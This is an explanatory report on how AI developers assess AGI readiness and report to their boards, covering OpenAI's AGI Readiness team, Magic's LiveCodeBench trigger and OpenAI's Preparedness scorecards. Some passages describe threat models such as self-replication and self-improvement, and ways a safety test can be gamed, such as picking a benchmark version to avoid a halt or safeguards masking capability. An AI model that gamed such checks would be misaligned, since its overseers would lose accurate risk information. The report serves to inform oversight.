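# AGI readiness assessments and board scorecards at AI developers

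## What readiness for AGI means and what a board has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. An AGI readiness assessment is a judgement about whether a company that builds advanced AI could handle such systems safely. A board scorecard is a short, regularly updated set of indicators that shows the company's directors how ready it is and what is missing. Many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Much of the information for a scorecard comes from work done under those policies. But very little of what directors see is public, so a company's promises, its own account of what it did, and the facts that outsiders have confirmed need separate treatment.

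AGI readiness became a less hypothetical subject on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Company executives said the release could mark the arrival of AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and can handle almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel; *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives this history. The definition with the most money behind it comes from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that this wording had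 not changed since at least March 2019.

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of jobs, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this by adapting human psychological tests in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Both models are now old, but their scores illustrate how the two definitions can still disagree. A system could do a great deal of paid work while failing badly on memory, so it could be close to AGI under OpenAI's definition and far from it under the paper's.

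Researchers were no closer to agreeing on what counts as AGI after Astra's release. Two weeks later, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI from the first large language models, because they could already do things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the companies adopted the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Neither OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nor Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA gave a definition, a test or a threshold when they announced AGI that month, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

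Even if people agree on a test, the score may depend on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether an AI can work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The AGI Society notes that Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps.

### What it means to be ready

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness until October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he defined being "ready for AGI" as, roughly, being prepared "to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". This definition describes the developer, not the model, so a company could be unready for the systems it already has or, in principle, ready for systems that nobody has built.

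Brundage distinguishes OpenAI's readiness to look after powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes governments' ability to regulate OpenAI and its competitors. A board has direct authority only over its own company, but it still needs to know something about the world's readiness, because the same model does more damage where hospitals and power companies have weak defences.

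He also separates being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He wrote that no leading AI company was ready and neither was the world, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He considered it much harder to say whether the companies and the world were on track, since that depended on how safety culture developed inside companies, how regulation changed their incentives, how fast AI improved and how difficult safety turned out to be. He was an insider and had told the board what he thought the gaps were, but the post does not list them, and his verdict concerns companies as they stood two years ago.

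A company that scores as unready for AGI may still be in decent shape if its models are weak and its safeguards are improving rapidly. The same score is a warning if its models are improving faster than its safeguards. Directors cannot tell these cases apart from a scorecard that shows neither dates nor a trend.

### What a scorecard can measure

Most indicators measure what the models can do or how well the safeguards work. A company may test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and how often its filters block requests for help with an attack. Good safeguard results mean little without the capability results, because a filter that lets through one such request in a thousand may be fine for a weak model but dangerous for a strong one.

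To be ready in Brundage's sense, a company also has to be able to act on bad news, however good its tests are. This ability is much harder to quantify. If an engineer finds a way round the filters two days before a launch, the news has to reach someone who has the authority to delay and is willing to use it. Published policies are often vague on this point. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of twelve developers and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final decision.

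### Pairing risks with controls

Capability results and safeguard results are most useful when a company decides in advance how strong its safeguards must be at a given level of capability. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrow a method for this from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The method uses key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a hacking test, and key control indicators, which are measures of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of times a month that users get past it. Each indicator has a threshold, and if a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the corresponding control threshold.

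The rule depends on a third quantity, the risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk that the company commits not to exceed. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. To keep the risk below that level, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain security level 3 on a scale of protection against theft of the model.

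Here is how such a rule might work, with invented figures. Suppose the yearly chance of criminals causing $500 million in damage has to stay below 1%, and they can cause it only by stealing the model. Experts estimate that criminals who stole it would have a 20% chance of causing that much damage. The yearly chance of theft then has to stay below 5%, because 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the company trains a better model and the experts raise their estimate to 50%, the chance of theft has to stay below 2%. Security that was adequate last year may therefore be inadequate now, although nothing about it has changed.

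Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so in principle a company can choose a tolerance and a capability level and work out the security it needs. Campos and colleagues point out that in practice developers have few defences against the gravest risks, so the safeguards are more or less fixed and capability is what a company can still limit. If a company cannot reach the required level of control, they want it to stop development until it can.

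The 20% figure is the weak spot because it has to come from expert judgement. Nobody has observed enough AI-assisted attacks to measure it. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys, in which specialists might say which hacking tasks a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. They concede that linking capabilities to risks remains difficult. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the same organisation, SaferAI, found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Even a rough pair of thresholds has some value, though, because the company has to write down, before it knows the test results, what would make it stop.

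### What the board does that managers do not

Managers run the tests, build the safeguards and usually recommend a release. The board's job is to decide how much risk the company may take, question the managers' account and, if necessary, stop a project.

Part of the case for having the board set the risk tolerance is that the alternatives are unavailable or unsuitable. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The FAA requires that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Where regulators have not set a tolerance for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to set and document one, but they do not say who inside the company should choose the figure. The executive who has to release the model by the end of the quarter is a poor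 choice, and the board is the only body that oversees that executive's decisions.

Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* that directors generally have a duty under corporate law to oversee issues critical to their company's mission. A company whose mission is safe AGI would struggle to argue that safety is not critical to that mission.

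At OpenAI, the task belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote, which gives him some distance from commercial decisions. The committee can also call a halt, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. How well this power works depends on what information the committee receives and when it receives it.

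Directors get most of their information about AGI readiness in summaries. OpenAI lists eleven people on its nonprofit's board, and only one of them, chief executive Sam Altman, also runs the company. The others cannot read thousands of test transcripts between meetings, and most would not know what to look for if they did. Campos and colleagues recommend that a central risk team, separate from the managers who make the risk decisions, prepare the information for the board. They also say that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news and soften bad news, so those at the top may receive only a small fraction of what they need. If each of four levels dropped a third of the bad news it received, about a fifth of the original would reach the board.

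Directors have good reason to choose the indicators and thresholds themselves, well before a launch. A manager can easily leave an awkward finding out of a free-form presentation, but will find it harder to omit a number that the board has seen every month for a year.

### The AGI clause

For several years OpenAI's directors also had to decide whether AGI had arrived, which is a different question from whether the company was ready for it. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. By 2023 OpenAI's website stated that the board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover it. Casey told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to this, but that it was unusual for a board to decide something so operationally specific.

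The test for AGI then moved far from the charter. Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, which The Information reported and Willison traces, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service depended on the panel's decision, as did the length of its access to OpenAI's research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The companies published no definition, criteria or list of members for the panel, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out.

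The arrangement lasted six months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the AGI clause, but Willison read that phrase as ending the clause. Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing support this reading. When a reporter there asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

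Directors would have learned almost nothing about safety from a ruling under the clause. A company could earn $100 billion from a harmless product, and a model could become dangerous in one field, such as hacking, long before anyone would call it general. The ruling would have settled who owned what, but a readiness decision is about whether the company should go ahead, and the board has to make one for every major model.

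### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Some critics think the term "AGI" should drop out of the discussion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for safety or for anything else businesses and governments need to decide. They argue that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, would not arrive in an event nobody could miss or have immediate effects on the world.

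Their argument rests on flaws in the existing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by its effect on the economy, which no laboratory can test in advance. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large medical experiments. Other definitions depend on whether a system truly understands or reasons as people do, which researchers find very hard to observe. Most of the rest rely on benchmark scores, but developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it very useful for anything else.

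The Astra launch partly supports them. OpenAI's president welcomed the world to the AGI era, but no contract changed as a result, and the experts continued to disagree.

Brundage would concede much of this. He called AGI an "overloaded phrase" that encourages people to think in terms of yes or no, and his own definition of readiness avoids the problem by referring to increasingly capable systems. A board that follows him can ask whether the company is ready for the next capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stated safeguards, rather than whether it is ready for AGI. A score of 60% on Cybench is observable on the day of the test, and a board can act on it if a control threshold is attached. I think this answers the claim that readiness has no usable object, whatever one makes of the word AGI.

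Developers have drawn up scales of general ability. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI run from "emerging" to "superhuman" and grade a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can do, with autonomy as a further dimension. OpenAI told its staff in 2024 about five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Goldman (2024) observed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that none of them is called AGI.

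Levels do not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish a model's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. Two companies with equally capable models could run very different risks if one lets its model change the company's internal systems without supervision. A scorecard therefore has to cover the model's permissions as well as its test results. A company that writes its own scale can also change it when a model gets uncomfortably close to the next level. DeepMind's scale refers to percentiles of human performance, but according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the step from percentile to level needs further specification and there is no established procedure for revisions. Brundage's team was still working on OpenAI's version when he left.

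## OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and Magic's AGI Readiness Policy

OpenAI and Magic, a much smaller company that builds AI for writing software, both used the phrase "AGI readiness" for work meant to keep their directors informed. OpenAI had a team that advised the board in private and could cover any subject. The team published no measurements of readiness, and its advice depended heavily on one senior person. Magic published a policy that promised its board test scores every quarter. The scores covered only coding, but the reporting could continue after any employee left.

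### What the AGI Readiness team did

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior advisor for AGI readiness. In that last role, he advised the board and led the AGI Readiness team.

By Brundage's account, the two teams started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and led work on the company's first several system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. They also published research on regulation, AI agents and the governance of computing power. Until shortly before the team ended, AGI Readiness included an Economic Research sub-team under Pamela Mishkin.

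Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would soon publish a paper about the team's unfinished work on the company's levels of AI. These levels may have been the most useful thing the team could have given the directors, because a board can decide in advance which safeguards each level requires. Without them, the closest the team came to a published result was Brundage's judgment that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

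That verdict is the same for every company, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was closer to being ready than its competitors. Brundage added that recent appointments to OpenAI's board were steps in the right direction for its safety and security culture, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. Without a public list of those gaps, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has closed any since.

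### Why Brundage left and where the work went

Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI and gave several reasons. He found it hard to write about all the topics he considered important because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed what it published. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and he felt he had done much of what he set out to do, including telling the board what OpenAI needed to change.

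Brundage wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that he had surely shown some bias despite his efforts. This matters for any readiness assessment that a company carries out on itself, because a manager with a launch to defend will probably find it even harder to be impartial than an adviser whose job was to point out gaps. Brundage later founded AVERI, an institute that works on external auditing of AI companies.

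Some observers suspected that Brundage had other reasons for leaving. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter report on the resignation, noted that OpenAI was reportedly trying to restructure as a for-profit company as a condition of keeping the $6.6 billion it had just raised. It also cited a Fortune report that more than half of the employees working on AGI safety had left within a few months. It quoted a commentator who argued that a policy adviser never runs out of things to say, so if Brundage felt finished, the executives had probably stopped listening.

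This is guesswork about motives. Brundage wrote nothing of the kind, and he told colleagues that OpenAI had offered to support his independent work. Obsolete allowed that he might have few complaints, but suggested that an employee who thinks a company's culture can still improve has another reason to be polite, because harsh public criticism could put off the safety-minded people the company needs to hire. If that explains his tone, it is weak evidence of whether he had complaints.

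OpenAI dissolved the team as Brundage left. The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had announced a month earlier. His post does not name anyone to take over advising the board on readiness.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. Her work had included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. In a note to colleagues, she said that with Brundage gone and the team disbanded, she could not see a place to continue this kind of work at OpenAI. She also urged them to take seriously the possibility that the company's approach to safety would not be enough for far more powerful systems. Her note is one person's account,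 but it shows that a company that breaks up a team and reassigns its work may lose the people who know how to do it.

OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, about sixteen months after announcing it, and reassigned the team's seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch.

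OpenAI has described the purpose of Mission Alignment in two different ways. According to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, the company had said the team focused on ensuring that its systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes OpenAI as calling it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If the second description is accurate, Mission Alignment may have inherited some of the readiness team's projects, but it never replaced that team, because explaining a company's mission to the public is a different job from telling its directors where the company falls short.

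### A separate team or shared work

OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. That team was supposed to work out within four years how to make superintelligent systems safe. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

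There is a reasonable case for spreading readiness work across a company. The people who train and release models are the first to see problems, and they can often fix them more easily than a reviewer brought in a week before launch. Having a dedicated readiness team may also lead other employees to think readiness isn't their responsibility. In his farewell message, which Obsolete reproduced, Brundage emphasized the role of ordinary employees. He told them that speaking up was an obligation and that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns.

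The chipmaker NVIDIA says in its safety framework that interviews with engineers can reveal early warning signs and informal safety practices that add to the results of formal tests. A small team elsewhere in the company could easily miss these signs and practices.

One reason for a separate team is that an engineer whose bonus depends on a release has an incentive to judge the company's readiness for it leniently. Another is that some questions belong to no product team, such as what the company must have in place two years from now. Stelling and colleagues argue that in other high-risk industries, independent risk officers and auditors help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They found little such oversight in AI developers' published frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive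 risk officer was also zero.

A separate team is not necessarily a powerful one, though. Superalignment never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites. Brundage describes giving advice but does not mention any power to delay a launch. A board that relied on such a team would have heard about problems but might have had no one below it who could act on them.

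NVIDIA's framework describes both separate risk teams, with the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions, and risk work in the daily routines of engineers and product managers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly divides the task. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for managing risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, for overseeing it, and for assuring the board or a similar body that it is adequate.

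This division suggests that OpenAI could safely move red-teaming and system cards to the teams that build and release models, but that assurance for the board should come from people who are not judging their own work. OpenAI's directors may have had other independent sources of advice after October 2024, perhaps through the Safety and Security Committee. If they did not, the reorganisation preserved much of the team's work but removed the part that mattered most to the board.

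### What Magic's policy covers

Eric Steinberger started Magic in 2022 to automate the software engineering needed to reach AGI, according to *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, one of Magic's investors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes at length from twelve developer policies, including Magic's AGI Readiness Policy, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

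The policy covers cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication and "potentially" biological weapons. For each of these, Magic gave examples of abilities that would call for strong safeguards.

| Threat | Abilities that would call for strong safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. With three months and $1 million of computing power, a talented computer science undergraduate has a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. |
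| AI research | The model dramatically speeds up the growth of effective computing power, or can replace senior machine-learning researchers. |
| Self-replication | With access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a prompt to do so, the model can fund itself through cybercrime and make any number of copies. |
| Biological weapons | With the model's help, a non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert can make a new biological threat. |

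These examples are fairly concrete, but engineers could not run them as tests. It is hard to see how anyone could measure whether a model cuts the cost of breaking a power grid tenfold without actually breaking one. Magic called the levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests with experts before it deployed frontier coding models. Until then, it would use an ordinary coding test to decide when the detailed tests were due.

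### The 50% trigger

Magic chose LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that its maintainers keep adding to. If a Magic model scored above 50% at the end of a training run, the company would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantially developing such models further or releasing them publicly.

Under the policy, if Magic passed the trigger before the tests were ready, it would "halt further model development" until they were. Once the tests existed, a result beyond a "red line" for any of the four threats would require safety measures. In the worst case, Magic would delay or pause development until it had mitigated or contained the danger.

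Magic's promise to halt is firmer than much of what other developers have written. Stelling and colleagues criticized phrases such as "may consider" in commitments to halt, and Magic's commitment contains no such qualifier. However, Magic does not specify who would order a halt. Under the policy of Naver, a Korean technology company, a working group chooses which risks go to the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

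Campos and colleagues want a threshold on a risk indicator to require a particular strength of safeguard. Passing Magic's threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench required the company to write tests and plan safeguards, but did not specify how strong the safeguards had to be. xAI, the other company that METR singles out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, set some of its thresholds for the safeguards themselves. Before deployment, its models must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test.

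Competition programming performance is a better proxy for some of Magic's four threats than for others. A model that gets much better at writing code will probably also get better at finding software flaws and helping with AI research. But a model could learn a lot about growing viruses without improving at programming, and the trigger would not detect the change. This gap was partly excusable because Magic was building coding models and had listed biological weapons only as a potential concern. A company with a general-purpose model would need another trigger.

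A test score also depends on how testers draw out a model's abilities, for example by giving it better tools or extra training. METR lists seven policies that commit developers to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, and Magic's is not among them. If a model scores 45% with a simple prompt and 55% with good tools, the choice of method decides whether the company has to act.

### What Magic's directors were to receive

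Under the policy, Magic's engineers run the public and private coding tests, possibly with outside advisers. If a model passes a threshold, they must immediately tell the company's leaders and the board. A designated staff member also reports to the board every quarter on how far Magic has implemented the policy and on its models' current scores.

Regular reports give directors time to prepare before a model passes the threshold. If they see scores of 31%, 38% and 46% in three successive quarters, they can tell that the next model may well pass 50% and ask whether the dangerous-capability tests will be ready. A board that hears only when the model passes the threshold has to choose between stopping work and ignoring its own policy.

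The report also shows progress on the policy alongside the scores, so directors can see whether capabilities are rising faster than the company's preparations.

Still, the two promised items leave out most of what a board would need, including results for the four threats themselves, the strength of the safeguards, security breaches, and incidents with models in use. Directors could learn that a model's coding score had risen from 46% to 54% without learning whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers. The engineers also run the tests and report warning signs, so the board's only numbers come from the people who built the model.

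SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, gave Magic's reporting arrangement a score of 10%. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes a criterion on the same subject, covering whether a company has "an established system" for combining its risk data and keeping top managers and directors informed. The five companies in that table scored between 0% and 75%.

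Judging by the criterion's wording, Magic probably scored low because it would report coding results without combining them with any other evidence. Those results measure capability and are little evidence of risk until someone connects them to possible harms. Magic had not established the system either, since the policy says only that someone "will be appointed" to run it.

Even so, 10% seems a little harsh. Magic promised its directors specific figures on a fixed schedule, which is rare in the policies METR collected. Under Amazon's framework, evaluations that exceed a critical threshold go to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of four of its own officers. Magic's report would have been thin, but it would have gone to directors, who can overrule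 management.

### How a coding threshold goes out of date

In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6. This is far above Magic's 50% threshold, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the clause that sets the threshold does not name a version of the benchmark, and different versions contain different problems.

Whether a model sets off the trigger can depend on which version of the benchmark is used. Suppose a model solves 60% of the older problems and 40% of the newer ones, which are harder or less familiar to it. On a version with only older problems, it scores 60% and sets off the trigger. On a version in which two-thirds of the problems are new, it scores about 47% and doesn't. An engineer who wanted to avoid a halt could choose the second version without violating the wording of that clause.

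Training data can also affect the score. A model that saw the problems and their solutions in training may look more capable than it is. Microsoft AI says it removed common benchmark material from its training data and emphasised coding, science and mathematics in a later stage of training. That emphasis may raise a coding score faster than the dangerous abilities the score is meant to indicate.

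Even so, a gap of nearly 38 percentage points remains. A score of 50% no longer shows that a model is unusually capable, but an old threshold is not dangerous in itself. A company that adopted Magic's rule today would probably pass 50% early and have to complete the full set of tests straight away, which errs on the side of caution.

However, the number becomes less useful to directors once every model is above the threshold, because they learn nothing from seeing it crossed. The benchmark also has little room to measure improvement as scores approach 100%, so a rise from 88% to 91% could accompany a large jump in hacking ability or none.

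An outdated threshold also creates pressure to raise it. Magic's policy allows this if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread freely without any significant risk of catastrophe. The rule makes some sense, because halting work on a model achieves little if equally capable ones are already in wide use and have proved harmless. But a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that one will not happen, and a company whose competitors all score above 80% will be tempted to accept it. The policy guards against this by requiring the board to approve any change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety.

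Magic also promised to test for dangerous capabilities before publicly deploying any model that exceeded the current frontier of coding performance. This threshold does not go out of date in the same way, because it moves with the industry. But if a competitor has already released a dangerous model, Magic could release an equally dangerous one without exceeding the frontier.

Other developers evaluate their systems on a schedule. Naver aims to do so every quarter, or sooner if a system's performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft's framework requires a first round of capability checks at least every six months. A company can still neglect scheduled checks, but they don't become obsolete as its models improve. Magic could have combined the two approaches by giving its 50% threshold an expiry date and requiring the board to renew or replace it then.

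It is unclear whether Magic's policy is still in force. METR included it among twelve existing policies in December 2025, but METR listed what companies had published without checking whether they complied. In the text METR quoted, Magic was still promising to publish a full set of safeguards by the time it finished implementing the policy.

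## OpenAI's Preparedness scorecard and the reports that replaced it

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks from its models. It promised its board a monthly report built around a scorecard, which rated four kinds of danger before and after safeguards. This was more than Magic promised its directors, who were to receive a coding score every quarter. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with two longer reports for an internal advisory group. These reports contain better evidence about safeguards, but the policy does not commit OpenAI to giving them to directors.

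### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Its scorecard covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. A fifth row was for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet identified.

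OpenAI would rate each category low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, a low-rated model could help attackers only with tasks such as translation. A medium one might double their speed at tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack. A high one could, without human help, find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them. A critical one could do this across all software, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them.

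Each category had two ratings. For the pre-mitigation rating, testers would look for the worst a model could do without safeguards, using tailored prompts and versions trained for the misuse in question. They would then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, which gave the post-mitigation rating. Three rules tied the ratings to decisions:

- OpenAI could release a model only if all its post-mitigation ratings were medium or lower.
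- It could develop a model further only if all those ratings were high or lower, although work to make the model safer could continue.
- If any pre-mitigation rating reached high, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft of the model.

The security rule used the pre-mitigation rating because someone who stole the model could get round the safeguards.

Each rating was a gate, a condition that a model had to meet however good its other ratings were. A single bad rating was enough to trigger a rule.

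### Working a scorecard through the rules

OpenAI published a completed scorecard as a template, with invented ratings.

| Rating before safeguards | Rating after safeguards | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Low | Persuasion, model autonomy |
| Low | Low | Cybersecurity, CBRN, unknown unknowns |

OpenAI could release this model and keep developing it, because every rating after safeguards is low. It would not have to strengthen its security, because no rating before safeguards is above medium. The "low" for unknown unknowns means very little, because people can't test for a danger they haven't thought of.

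A one-word rating could summarize a lot of evidence. The tests behind the template's persuasion rating included whether employees would enter their login details on a fake site after reading a model-written email, and whether a biology laboratory would approve subtly dangerous research proposals.

OpenAI worked through an example in which a model's persuasion rating before safeguards is high. The Preparedness team reports the new rating, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, accepts the evidence. The company must then protect the model from theft, for example by foreign disinformation groups, and cannot release it until safeguards bring the rating down to medium. The chief executive approves the plan, and the board, which has received all the documents, does not overrule him. An outside auditor confirms the lower rating, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and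 the release goes ahead.

In OpenAI's other example, the team discovers a better way of prompting its models and forecasts that one still in training will reach a critical risk rating in cybersecurity within six months. Because of that forecast alone, OpenAI has to stop training the model until it has safeguards that would keep the rating at high. It could then resume development but not release the model, because release requires a rating of medium or below.

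### Why the ratings after safeguards misled

The stricter rules probably restricted little while the scorecard was in use. OpenAI wrote in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It expected that to change soon, which would have made a weakness in the scorecard matter more.

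OpenAI now called it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on a model with safeguards. Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus but refuses to answer the test questions. Its score drops to almost nothing, and its rating falls from high to low. A patient user who rephrases the request may still get the answer, but a director could easily take the low score to mean that the danger is gone.

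Campos and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring capability and control separately. OpenAI moved in the same direction in 2025.

### Two thresholds and two reports

The second version replaces the four levels with two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new one with no ready precedent. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. That is fair for the release decision, which depended only on the line between medium and high, but a rise from low to medium would have given directors some warning that a model was approaching high.

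OpenAI also changed the categories it tracks, which are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a model's ability to replicate itself, to a list of subjects for further research. To qualify for tracking, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring that a danger be measurable is awkward for a board, because a danger can drop off the tracked list when nobody knows how to test for it.

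OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its risks needed responses from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the company's earlier description of critical persuasion, in which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. It is hard to see why a policy on severe harm would exclude a model with that ability, even if others also had to respond to it.

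The first of the two new reports, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs closer study, for example by outside experts or in a biology laboratory. The scores alone don't settle this decision, because the group also considers how reliable the tests were.

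If a model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk, and any limitations in the evidence. OpenAI's examples of usable measures include how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered way around the safeguards and how many accounts a tester can create without detection. A director can learn much more from these measures than from a rating of "low".

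The report is harder to turn into a decision than the scorecard was. The advisory group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient. The 2023 levels were also defined in words, but a director without technical training could see whether a rating was above medium.

The required safeguards also vary by category. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. That level requires only security controls, while High in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against the model itself before OpenAI uses it widely for its own work.

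OpenAI had not specified safeguards for models at the Critical level, and it committed to halt further development of any such model until it had. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap and the lack of detail about the tests. A commitment to halt is a reasonable placeholder, but the company would have to write the missing standards when it had the most to lose from delay.

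### The competitor clause

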